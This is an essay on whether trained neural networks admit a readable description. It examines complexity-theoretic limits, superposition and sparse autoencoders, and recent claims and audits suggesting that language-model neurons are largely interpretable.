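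The practical version is plausible if the manual has to list cases, for the same reason that nobody can list a large network's linear regions. The in-principle version fails because a description doesn't have to be a list of cases. For example, a few equations describe how the planets move, even though they all pull on one another continuously. Similarly, in the ten-weight network from the previous section, each neuron's new value depends on both neurons' old values, but "store x₀ and subtract it from x₁" still describes the computation. Cheng compares a description in discrete symbols to a mosaic of an oil painting, which can approximate the original ever more closely but never match it. But a computer stores activations with a limited number of digits, so the activations being described are also discrete.

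Cheng also doubts that machines could produce the explanation for us, arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a language model from explaining itself and that a larger model that explained it would need explaining in turn. But Gödel's theorem is about true statements that a consistent formal system cannot prove, and it doesn't prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself. As an exercise, programmers write programs that print their own source code. The regress would matter only if we had to understand the larger model before using what it found. When Claude picked out induction heads from a set of weights, Kundu could check the choices by running the network, without knowing how Claude had made them.

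### Concepts as approximations

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky made a more careful argument in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), when connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with neural networks, was new. He supposes that a concept such as the word "go" is a pattern of activity across many units, and that each unit takes part in many patterns. The network's equations apply to the units, so an analyst has to work out how one pattern affects another, and can usually do so only approximately. Smolensky concludes that a description in terms of concepts can't be complete, formal and precise all at once, as a description of the units can. He compares the description in terms of concepts to classical mechanics and the description of the units to quantum mechanics.

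He offers this as a hypothesis about human intuition, and says he is formulating the connectionist approach without defending its scientific merits. He also limits the claim to what is "generally tractable", so it is more about what analysts can work out than about what exists. Even if the hypothesis is true of language models, many readable descriptions of them could still exist.

Smolensky's argument is about the concepts that people consciously use when they do a task, but a source-level description can use finer ones. His own example is a network that turns English verbs into the past tense. Its variables include "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", a long name, but one a phonetician could reason with.

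An approximate description can also be good enough. Engineers rely on classical mechanics because physicists know where it is inaccurate. Smolensky thinks a theory of networks should similarly explain where and why the symbolic approximation holds. ARC did this for the ten-weight network when it worked out where the rule "choose the smaller number" fails.

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a famous paper from the same year, attacks connectionism but leads to a more hopeful conclusion about describing networks. In it, Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that human thought is compositional, meaning that complex thoughts contain simpler ones as parts and get their meaning from those parts and how they fit together. This explains why someone who can think that Ann taught Bo can also think that Bo taught Ann, and why people can understand an unlimited number of new sentences.

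Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine has a rule for writing P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. Because P and Q are variables, the rule works on expressions of any length, including new ones. The network has a node labelled "A and B" that excites another labelled "A". The node for "A and B" has no part that means A. The labels are only for human readers and don't affect how the network behaves, and it would need another connection to infer C from "C and D". They conclude that the mind is not a network of this kind, although a network might serve as the hardware for a symbolic system. *Connectionism and the language of thought* summarises this as a dilemma: either networks merely associate unstructured items, which cannot explain much of thought, or they implement symbolic processes and add nothing to our account of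 thinking.

If a network could handle language well only by implementing a symbolic program, then every network that handled language well would contain a program to recover, which would help anyone trying to describe a language model. But the dilemma assumes that networks have no structured representations of their own. Chater and Oaksford (1990) reply in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had already tried many times to build such representations into networks.

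Trained language models seem to develop some structure of this kind without anyone designing it. An induction head, for example, acts much like a rule with variables, since it works even on random characters. *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes a more elaborate case, in which a model is told that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and can answer correctly about both her belief and the cup. The essay reports a shared place in the activations that holds a colour without marking whose view it is, and a separate small set of directions that selects whether the answer follows Anna's belief or reality. Changing those directions switched the model between the two answers while the stored colour stayed the same, and this worked in several families of models.

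According to the essay, when interpretability succeeds, researchers disproportionately find slots and pointers like these. But the successes may be a biased sample, because people who look for program-like parts will recognise those parts most easily. Smolensky rejects the view that a network as a whole exactly implements a symbolic program, and a network can contain program-like parts without doing that. The examples count against Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of networks as mere associations, but they don't show that a description in terms of concepts would be more than an approximation.

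### What the theorems on length prove

Several recent papers try to settle by proof whether a readable description can exist. They measure a description by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f. The folding network from the previous section has a low Kolmogorov complexity on inputs between 0 and 1, despite its many linear pieces, because a program of a few lines computes the same function. The choice of programming language makes little difference, since a program in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length. No general method can calculate K(f), so in practice people can only find upper limits on it by writing programs that compute f.

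*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function g that is meant to match the model f. Its "Complexity Gap Theorem" uses K, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The theorem states that if K(g) is less than K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

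This is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definition. It also compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model's behaviour, which may be much shorter than the model's list of weights. It does not support the claim that no description exists, because Rao also proves that a perfect explanation always exists and that the shortest one has complexity exactly K(f).

The theorem does not establish how often a shorter explanation is wrong. Suppose the post office began delivering parcels of exactly 17.3 kg for free. The old postage function would then be slightly simpler than the new rules and wrong for a single weight. The theorem applies equally to that function and to one that returns zero for every parcel, which is also simpler than the new rules but wrong for nearly all parcels.

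Rao's result doesn't identify the inputs where the explanation fails. They might be questions that people ask every day or gibberish that nobody will ever type. The result also doesn't determine how bad the errors are. It only sets a lower limit on the worst error, equal to the smallest possible difference between a right output and a wrong one. That means a wrong answer if the model answers yes or no, but it could mean a difference in the last decimal place if the model produces probabilities.

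Rao gets a stronger result for random functions. A function that gives a random yes or no for each string of n bits needs a table with 2ⁿ entries. The counting argument in Rao's proof shows that, with high probability, all explanations up to about 18% of the table's length are wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, which is a striking result. Rao states that this holds even for explanations nearly as long as the table, but that can't be right, because someone could copy 90% of the table, guess the rest, and be wrong about 5% of the time. The result is also about random functions, whereas a language model is useful because language isn't random.

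The paper also argues that the complexity of explaining smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This can hold only for the functions that are hardest to explain, since a function that always returns 7 is smooth and has a one-line explanation. Rao also finds that explaining a model's behaviour in a limited region can be much simpler than explaining all of it.

A newer proof goes further by bringing in how well the model performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, require a completely faithful explanation to let a fixed procedure compute the model's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Let L be the length of this explanation in bits, Q(y|x) the probability that the model gives to output y for input x, and C(y|x) the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality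 is:

```
L + average of −log₂ Q(y|x)  ≥  average of C(y|x)
```

The average is over inputs and their correct outputs. The middle term measures how badly the model predicts these outputs, and is zero if the model always gives them a probability of 1.

If the right outputs are complex, meaning that even the shortest program that produces them is long, the model must either predict them badly or have a long explanation. Anyone who can compute the model's probabilities from an explanation can use them to compress its outputs, so that an output with a probability of 1/8 takes up about three bits. The explanation and the compressed output together amount to a program that produces the output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. This argument makes Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons precise, and extends it from the model to any complete description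 of the model.

However, the inequality is a weak constraint when applied to individual replies. A program can always contain a reply word for word, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of the reply. If replies average 3,000 characters, the inequality cannot require an explanation longer than about 3,000 characters, or roughly a page. A stronger constraint would require much longer outputs, such as a million replies treated as one.

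A complete description of a large model would still very likely be long. Suzuki and Wang infer that it would be unreadable, because people can read and remember only so much. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. The recommendation is sensible, but the inference holds only if understanding a description means having all of it in mind at once. People use encyclopaedias that are far too long to remember by looking things up. Short descriptions can also be impossible to follow, since the shortest program for a function might be a cryptic string that takes centuries to run.

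### Processes without a shortcut

Even a short description of a system may not let anyone predict what it will do. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its result than to carry out all its steps. Cheng reports that Wolfram extends this idea to machine learning. If some of the power of learned systems comes from irreducible processes, then requiring the systems to be understandable would deprive them of that power.

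Wolfram's standard example of such a process is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, which changes according to Rule 30:

```python
def step(cells):
    n = len(cells)
    return [cells[i-1] ^ (cells[i] | cells[(i+1) % n]) for i in range(n)]
```

A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1 in a long row of zeros, the pattern grows to 111, then 11001, then 1101111, then 110010001. The middle cell's values start 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continue in a way that looks random. The obvious way to find the millionth value is to compute all the rows before it.

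Rule 30 therefore has a complete, exact and readable description that is three lines long. If it is irreducible, then irreducibility is compatible with a source-level description and only limits how a reader can use it. Even then, a reader can answer some questions from the rule without running it, such as by proving that the two outermost cells of the pattern are always 1.

Programmers can have all of a program's source code and still need to run it to find out what it does. Rice's theorem even rules out a procedure that decides such questions for every program. Even so, the code helps programmers find faults and make targeted changes. The behavior of a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning may be hard to predict for similar reasons, but that isn't evidence that we can't describe the steps it takes.

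### The case for a hidden program

None of these arguments rules out a readable description, but that doesn't show that one exists. Many interpretability researchers think one does, because they regard deep learning as a form of program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that fit some data. The theoretical ideal for such a search is Solomonoff induction, developed in the 1960s, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can carry this out, but the hypothesis is that training a neural network achieves something similar in a practical way. A "program" here means a computation made of simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs.

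The main theoretical argument that networks learn functions built from simple steps is that they could not store arbitrary ones. A table for an arbitrary yes-or-no function of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ entries, too many for any network. But some functions of 100 bits are easy to compute in steps. For example, 99 operations on two bits at a time are enough to tell whether the number of ones is odd. Neural networks can imitate any calculation of this kind with a reasonable number of neurons. They do well on images and text with far fewer weights than an arbitrary function would need, so the functions they learn must have some special structure, and a composition of simple steps is a good candidate.

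The argument has a gap, because training might not find a program even where a short one exists. A standard example is checking whether an unknown selection of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A tiny program can do this, but the usual training methods fail to find it when the selection is large. The hypothesis therefore also depends on examples of networks that did learn a program. One good example is a small transformer that moved from memorising sums to a general method for modular addition. Researchers have also traced how the image classifier InceptionV1 recognises a car by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which are themselves built from simpler detectors.

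Clean results like these are rare, and most come from small or unusually constrained networks. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that researchers may have been using the wrong tools. They cite an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running old video games. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and recorded which games stopped working, but learned little about how the chip processes information, even though it was running programs by design. The experiment is a good reason not to treat a failed search as proof that nothing is there. But if messy results never count against the hypothesis, it is hard to see what would refute it. Even if the hypothesis were true, it wouldn't guarantee a readable description, since a program made of simple steps can be as unreadable as a list of weights.

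### Whether a human could follow it

In one sense, people can already follow everything a language model does, because they could do its multiplications by hand. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 25 years to compute each token of Qwen3.5-0.8B's output, and would then know which token the model produces but not why. The claim that no human could follow a description of the model must therefore be about whether people could understand the concepts in the description, as well as how long following it would take.

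*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses the worst case, in which a model relies on "alien concepts". These concepts matter to the model's computation, but nobody could translate them into terms a human understands. Unfamiliar concepts that people can learn with effort and good explanations don't count. If most of a model's computation depends on alien concepts, people might be unable to understand even a complete and well-organised description of it.

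The opposite view is called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, memory aids and other tools. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch and rests on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so perhaps any mind that can explain things can understand another such mind's explanations.

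The analogy doesn't establish much on its own, because a person with paper can imitate a computation without understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the principle. They leave it to others to define the class of systems it covers, decide how to measure "most", and prove or refute the result. But they show that the principle matters, because if its weak form is false, mechanistic interpretability cannot achieve its aim of explaining networks to people.

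*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that logical and probabilistic models look clear mainly because of the labels on their variables. In a well-known example of such a model, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics would be the same if the variables were about sleep and exercise, or if their names were random strings. According to the post, working out what the variables correspond to in the world is the main task of interpretability, and it is no easier for these models than for neural networks.

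The postage function can show how much labels contribute. Here it is without them:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = 9 if b else 4
    if a > 20:
        c = c / 2
    return c * a
```

A reader can still predict that f(30, True) is 135, study one line at a time, and replace 9 with 10. But they can no longer tell that the function is about parcels, or that halving the rate on the whole of *a* is odd. So they need the labels to find the fault, though the structure of the code is enough for several of the other uses.

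Some comments on the post make related objections. One is that a method that needs five unlabelled parameters for a task is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, although neither would be easy to interpret if the counts were a trillion and a quadrillion. Another is that if researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known method of inference on a huge probabilistic model, they would count it as a great advance even before they knew what the variables meant. With an explicit probabilistic model, they know the method and the kind of model from the start. A third is that the real difference is between designing a system and training it, because a neural network is easy to interpret if someone has chosen the meaning of each neuron in advance.

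The commenters also disagree about whether a useful model can be readable. One suggests that anything simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Another replies with three large programs that people wrote: the Unity game engine; Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light falls in animated films; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand completely, but they are useful and far easier to interpret than a trained network. They count as readable if that means someone can look up any part and understand it, though they may not if one person has to understand the whole program.

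The people who wrote these programs named the parts as they went along. A learned model of the whole world would contain everything from "tires are usually black" to hints for choosing a method of proof. One sceptical commenter asks how anyone could automatically put English labels on the physicist Edward Witten's mathematical intuitions.

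## Choosing the variables: neurons or learned features

The programmer who wrote the postage function chose its variables beforehand, but anyone describing a trained language model has to choose them after training. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but for several years much of the field considered them too muddled to label individually, and trained extra networks to find better variables. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this view rested on a misreading of the evidence. He had helped establish the view while at OpenAI, and now works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of neural networks.

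### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron makes a poor variable because its activation doesn't show which of those things is in the input.

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then helps represent many features. This helps only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features that are present together interfere with one another.

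Suppose a network has only two numbers to record whether a text is in French, is a recipe or is about chess. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with the three directions spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for recipes and (−0.5, −0.87) for chess. To store a text, it multiplies each direction by the strength of that feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored point with the feature's direction, then applies a ReLU, which turns negative results into zero.

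| Features present | Stored point | Dot products (French, recipe, chess) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| French and recipe | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| French, and recipe at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly, because the ReLU removes the other two readings. In a French recipe, both features are recovered at half strength. If a French text is only slightly like a recipe, the recipe feature is lost, and a text with all three features looks the same as a text with none. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. If the features occur independently, two or more coincide in only about one text out of 3,400 when each occurs in one text out of 100, but in half of all texts when each occurs in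 half.

Each of the three directions has one meaning, but neither of the two stored numbers does. The second number is 0.87 for a recipe and −0.87 for a text about chess, so anyone who treated it as a variable would call it polysemantic.

Features can interfere with each other much less in a space with more dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 1/32, so one feature changes the reading of another by about 3%. If N features are present at equal strength, their effects partly cancel and add up to about √N/32. That is about 10% of the feature's own strength for ten features and about 100% for a thousand.

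Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this kind on artificial data. A network with two dimensions for five features learned only the two most important features when all five were common, but stored more than two when they were rare. This showed that training can produce superposition. The experiments mainly demonstrated storage, though they also found simple circuits that computed absolute values in superposition. Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

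A neuron can also look polysemantic without any superposition. A network could multiply x and y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. A neuron for x + y fires when either number is large, so someone who varied x and y separately would conclude that it represents two features. But the network is storing two quantities in two dimensions, and the neuron looks polysemantic only because the observer chose x and y as the variables instead of x + y and x − y.

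### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If features are overlapping directions, people have to find the directions before they can use them as variables. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose on recorded activations, h, from the model they are studying:

```
encoder:    f = ReLU(E·h + e)
decoder:    ĥ = D·f + d
minimise:   |h − ĥ|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)
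```

The encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, f, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild an approximation of h, written ĥ. Training minimises a loss with two terms, the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between h and ĥ, and a sparsity penalty. Every nonzero entry of f raises the penalty, so training tends to leave only a few entries nonzero for any one input. Each entry has its own direction in latent space, given by a column of D. Researchers name an entry by reading the texts for which it is large, so they don't have to supply a list of concepts in advance.

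Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the example above and encodes points by taking dot products, as before. For a French text, f is (1, 0, 0) and ĥ equals h. For a French recipe, f is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so ĥ is (0.25, 0.43), although h is (0.5, 0.87). The right features are active, but the reconstruction is only half as long as h.

The penalty also shrinks features below their true strength. When a single feature is present at strength 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the learned value is 0.9 even though nothing interferes with the feature. Later designs reduce this shrinkage by keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries, or by setting entries below a threshold to zero and leaving the rest unchanged.

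The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, contains whatever the model represents that the autoencoder has no feature for. This may include rare concepts, or quantities that follow a curve instead of a single direction. The size of the error is a poor measure of its importance, because later layers may depend heavily on a small part of h. Researchers therefore also run the model with ĥ in place of h and measure how much worse its predictions get. A description in terms of f is strictly a description of this altered model. Describing the original model would require adding the error as another, unnamed variable with a thousand or more dimensions.

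A small reconstruction error wouldn't prove that an autoencoder has found the right features. Splitting one entry at strength 1 into two entries at strength ½ with the same direction changes the list of variables but leaves the reconstruction and the penalty the same. Experiments on networks with random weights have also shown that the usual summary scores are often not enough to distinguish learned features from artefacts. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, adds that autoencoders can reconstruct activations accurately and still have polysemantic entries and cause serious errors in the model's behaviour. Claflin proposes that this happens because the activations also encode how features combine, which a list of separate features leaves out.

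Even so, sparse autoencoders dominated the field for a time. In a 2023 Anthropic study, a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, and Cammarata explains that this score meant the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened the features for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in all its answers. The method required a lot of computing. Google's Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, used more than a fifth as much as training GPT-3 did. By 2025 Anthropic had largely moved on to other kinds of learned features.

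### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Cammarata's case begins with the image models that gave rise to the idea of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car among unrelated neurons so that later layers could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also has an ordinary explanation for the cat-and-car neuron, which he thinks responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

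Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design changes meant to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest ones covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several more specific ones. This is not the result we would expect if networks combined unrelated things in one neuron when they ran out of neurons, because the smallest versions would then do so the most.

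This is good evidence that much of the disorder in InceptionV1 came from its design. For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with about 32 billion weights. In this model, and in many other current ones, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums of its inputs, one of which first goes through the Swish function. If the Swish part is 1.76, the activation is 5.28 when the other sum is 3 and −5.28 when it is −3. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is called a pole, and the audits count poles instead of neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

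Counting by pole makes a network look cleaner than counting by neuron. A neuron that was positive for recipes and negative for chess would count as two clean poles, although it stores two features in one number. Superposition in Elhage and colleagues' networks began this way, with two features in exactly opposite directions. But counting by pole is fair when choosing variables, because a description can easily treat the positive and negative parts of a number separately.

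Cammarata contrasts his 90% with a 2023 result from a project he started at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. By the project's most generous measure, only 5,203 of them (about 1.7%) were interpretable, meaning that the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations.

These two percentages measure different things. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 10 on one token in a thousand, always in a text about Colorado, and randomly 0.5 or −0.5 on every other token. The explanation "Colorado" predicts every strong activation but accounts for only about 29% of the variance, because there are so many weak ones. This neuron would fail a test that requires an explanation to account for half of the variance, even though it clearly has one main function. The two projects also studied different models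 with different tools, so comparing the figures doesn't show how much cleaner neurons have become.

Cammarata himself warns against relying on the exact number, because it depends on how seriously one takes weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. One neuron in the audit responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool assigned this neuron several unrelated functions, but the tool used only the preceding text and did not identify that the neuron often activates when the word "boat" is about to appear.

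He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings from old ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Researchers can check such a history by saving copies of the network as it trains. The history makes the mixture less arbitrary, but a reader who wants to use the neuron as a variable still has to know everything it responds to now. A long enough chain can also connect almost any two things, so the claim that a neuron's meanings are related needs a clear limit on the chain's length.

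### Testing descriptions of neurons

In November Goodfire published more systematic experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of a single large one. A router sends each token to a few of these experts, and a shared expert processes every token.

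Tigges and colleagues tested how many activations the model needs. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. (The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.) If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. Weak activations are the hardest to explain, so it helps that removing them has little effect on the loss.

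But the 320 strongest neurons change from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable. An average over many tokens can also hide serious damage to a skill the model rarely uses. The test also doesn't show what any neuron means, so a model could pass it even if its few strong neurons were all unintelligible.

To find out what neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the results into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

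A neuron with two modes can still serve as a variable if the description specifies when each applies. Compilers often reuse one processor register for several variables, and reverse engineers work out which variable it holds at each point. *NeuronScope* (2026) similarly groups the texts that activate a polysemantic neuron by concept and writes a separate explanation for each group.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. A judge model, given only the description, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Few random passages are about anywhere near Colorado, so "places in the western United States" might do almost as well as "Colorado". Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Even 95% accuracy can mean many false alarms. If a neuron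 fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind, it will flag about 50 passages by mistake for every one it flags correctly.

Simulation is more demanding, because the judge has to estimate how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions slightly worse, and putting the estimates in its place should repair some of the damage. For strong activations, the estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that was repairable, the estimates would lower the loss by about 0.006. This is impressive for a description in ordinary language, but it doesn't establish that descriptions could replace thousands of neurons at once, when errors in one layer would carry into the next.

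The judge could also use the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is perhaps the best evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the neurons, because a description that reflected only a coincidence in the collection would be unlikely to lead to a stronger example. A neuron could still also respond to things its description omits.

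All these results depend on the texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations in which a model does something unexpected. It suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than they could by reading the prompt alone.

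People can also misjudge a neuron by looking only at what makes it fire. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running total, so one can instead examine what that vector does to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it adds "John", but an automated description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure can't be used to check Cammarata's 90%, because it measures what a neuron does on a single occasion, while he counts all the jobs that a pole has.

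One clear advantage of neurons over the entries of an autoencoder is that their values are exact. A description in terms of neurons has no reconstruction error, though it can be wrong about what a value means. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

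### How many neurons one prediction needs

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have ordinary MLPs instead of experts.

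In the dense models, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell as the models got bigger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number that had to stay on rose about twentyfold. The other dense families followed the same pattern, though less steeply.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
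|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone who wants to read a description, the number of neurons involved matters more than their share of the total. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, reading the 286,000 lines behind a single token at ten seconds each would take 33 days without sleep.

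The comparison between sizes isn't quite even, because larger models usually start with a lower loss. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 if the loss is 3 but only 0.058 if it is 2, so the test was stricter for larger models, which may account for some of the increase. The test also requires a model to keep nearly all of its accuracy on every kind of token. Explaining one particular answer may require far fewer neurons, as researchers have found when tracing circuits built from neurons.

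In Goodfire's own model, Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai also counted that expert's neurons, the overall proportion of neurons that stayed on under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced it to 12% for the same loss.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are, because the router limits which tokens each expert receives. If an expert receives only tokens from medical texts, its neurons can't fire on anything else, however unselective they are. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. It also hasn't tested Cammarata's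 90% figure, which is about what neurons mean, but plans to do so next.

### What the names leave out

The best-known objections to Cammarata's essay date from October, before the experiments came out. *Media Monitor* reports three of them from MIT Technology Review's article. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. According to a headline in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of ARC said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture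 of the field.

Goodfire's November paper partly answers Potts's remark about a hunch, since it contains measurements, though from one model. It does less to answer Hilton. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because people can know what a model's variables mean without knowing how the model combines them. Someone who had only the names `weight_kg`, `abroad` and `rate` from the postage function could guess that heavier parcels cost more, but couldn't know that a 21 kg parcel costs less than a 20 kg one. With more variables, the names leave even more possibilities open. Ten yes-or-no variables, all clearly named, can determine an eleventh in 2¹⁰²⁴ different ways, a number with 309 digits.

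A neural network's weights specify how its neurons combine, but there are a great many connections to read. A complete glossary of the MLP neurons in Qwen3.5-0.8B would have 86,016 entries, or twice as many if each pole of a neuron had its own. About 3.5 billion pairs of these neurons have one that can directly affect the other in a later layer, not counting anything attention carries between positions. Most of these connections may be too weak to matter for any particular prompt, but the glossary wouldn't show which ones.

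Superposition may also make the connections harder to read, even if the neurons are clean. Every neuron in Qwen3.5-0.8B adds its output to the residual stream, a vector of 1,024 numbers that passes from layer to layer. There are 84 neurons for each dimension of this vector, so their output directions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because it is much more necessary in the residual stream. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If Linsefors is right, many of the 3.5 billion connections are nonzero but meaningless. They are small side effects of storing too many directions in too few dimensions, like the half-strength readings for the French recipe.

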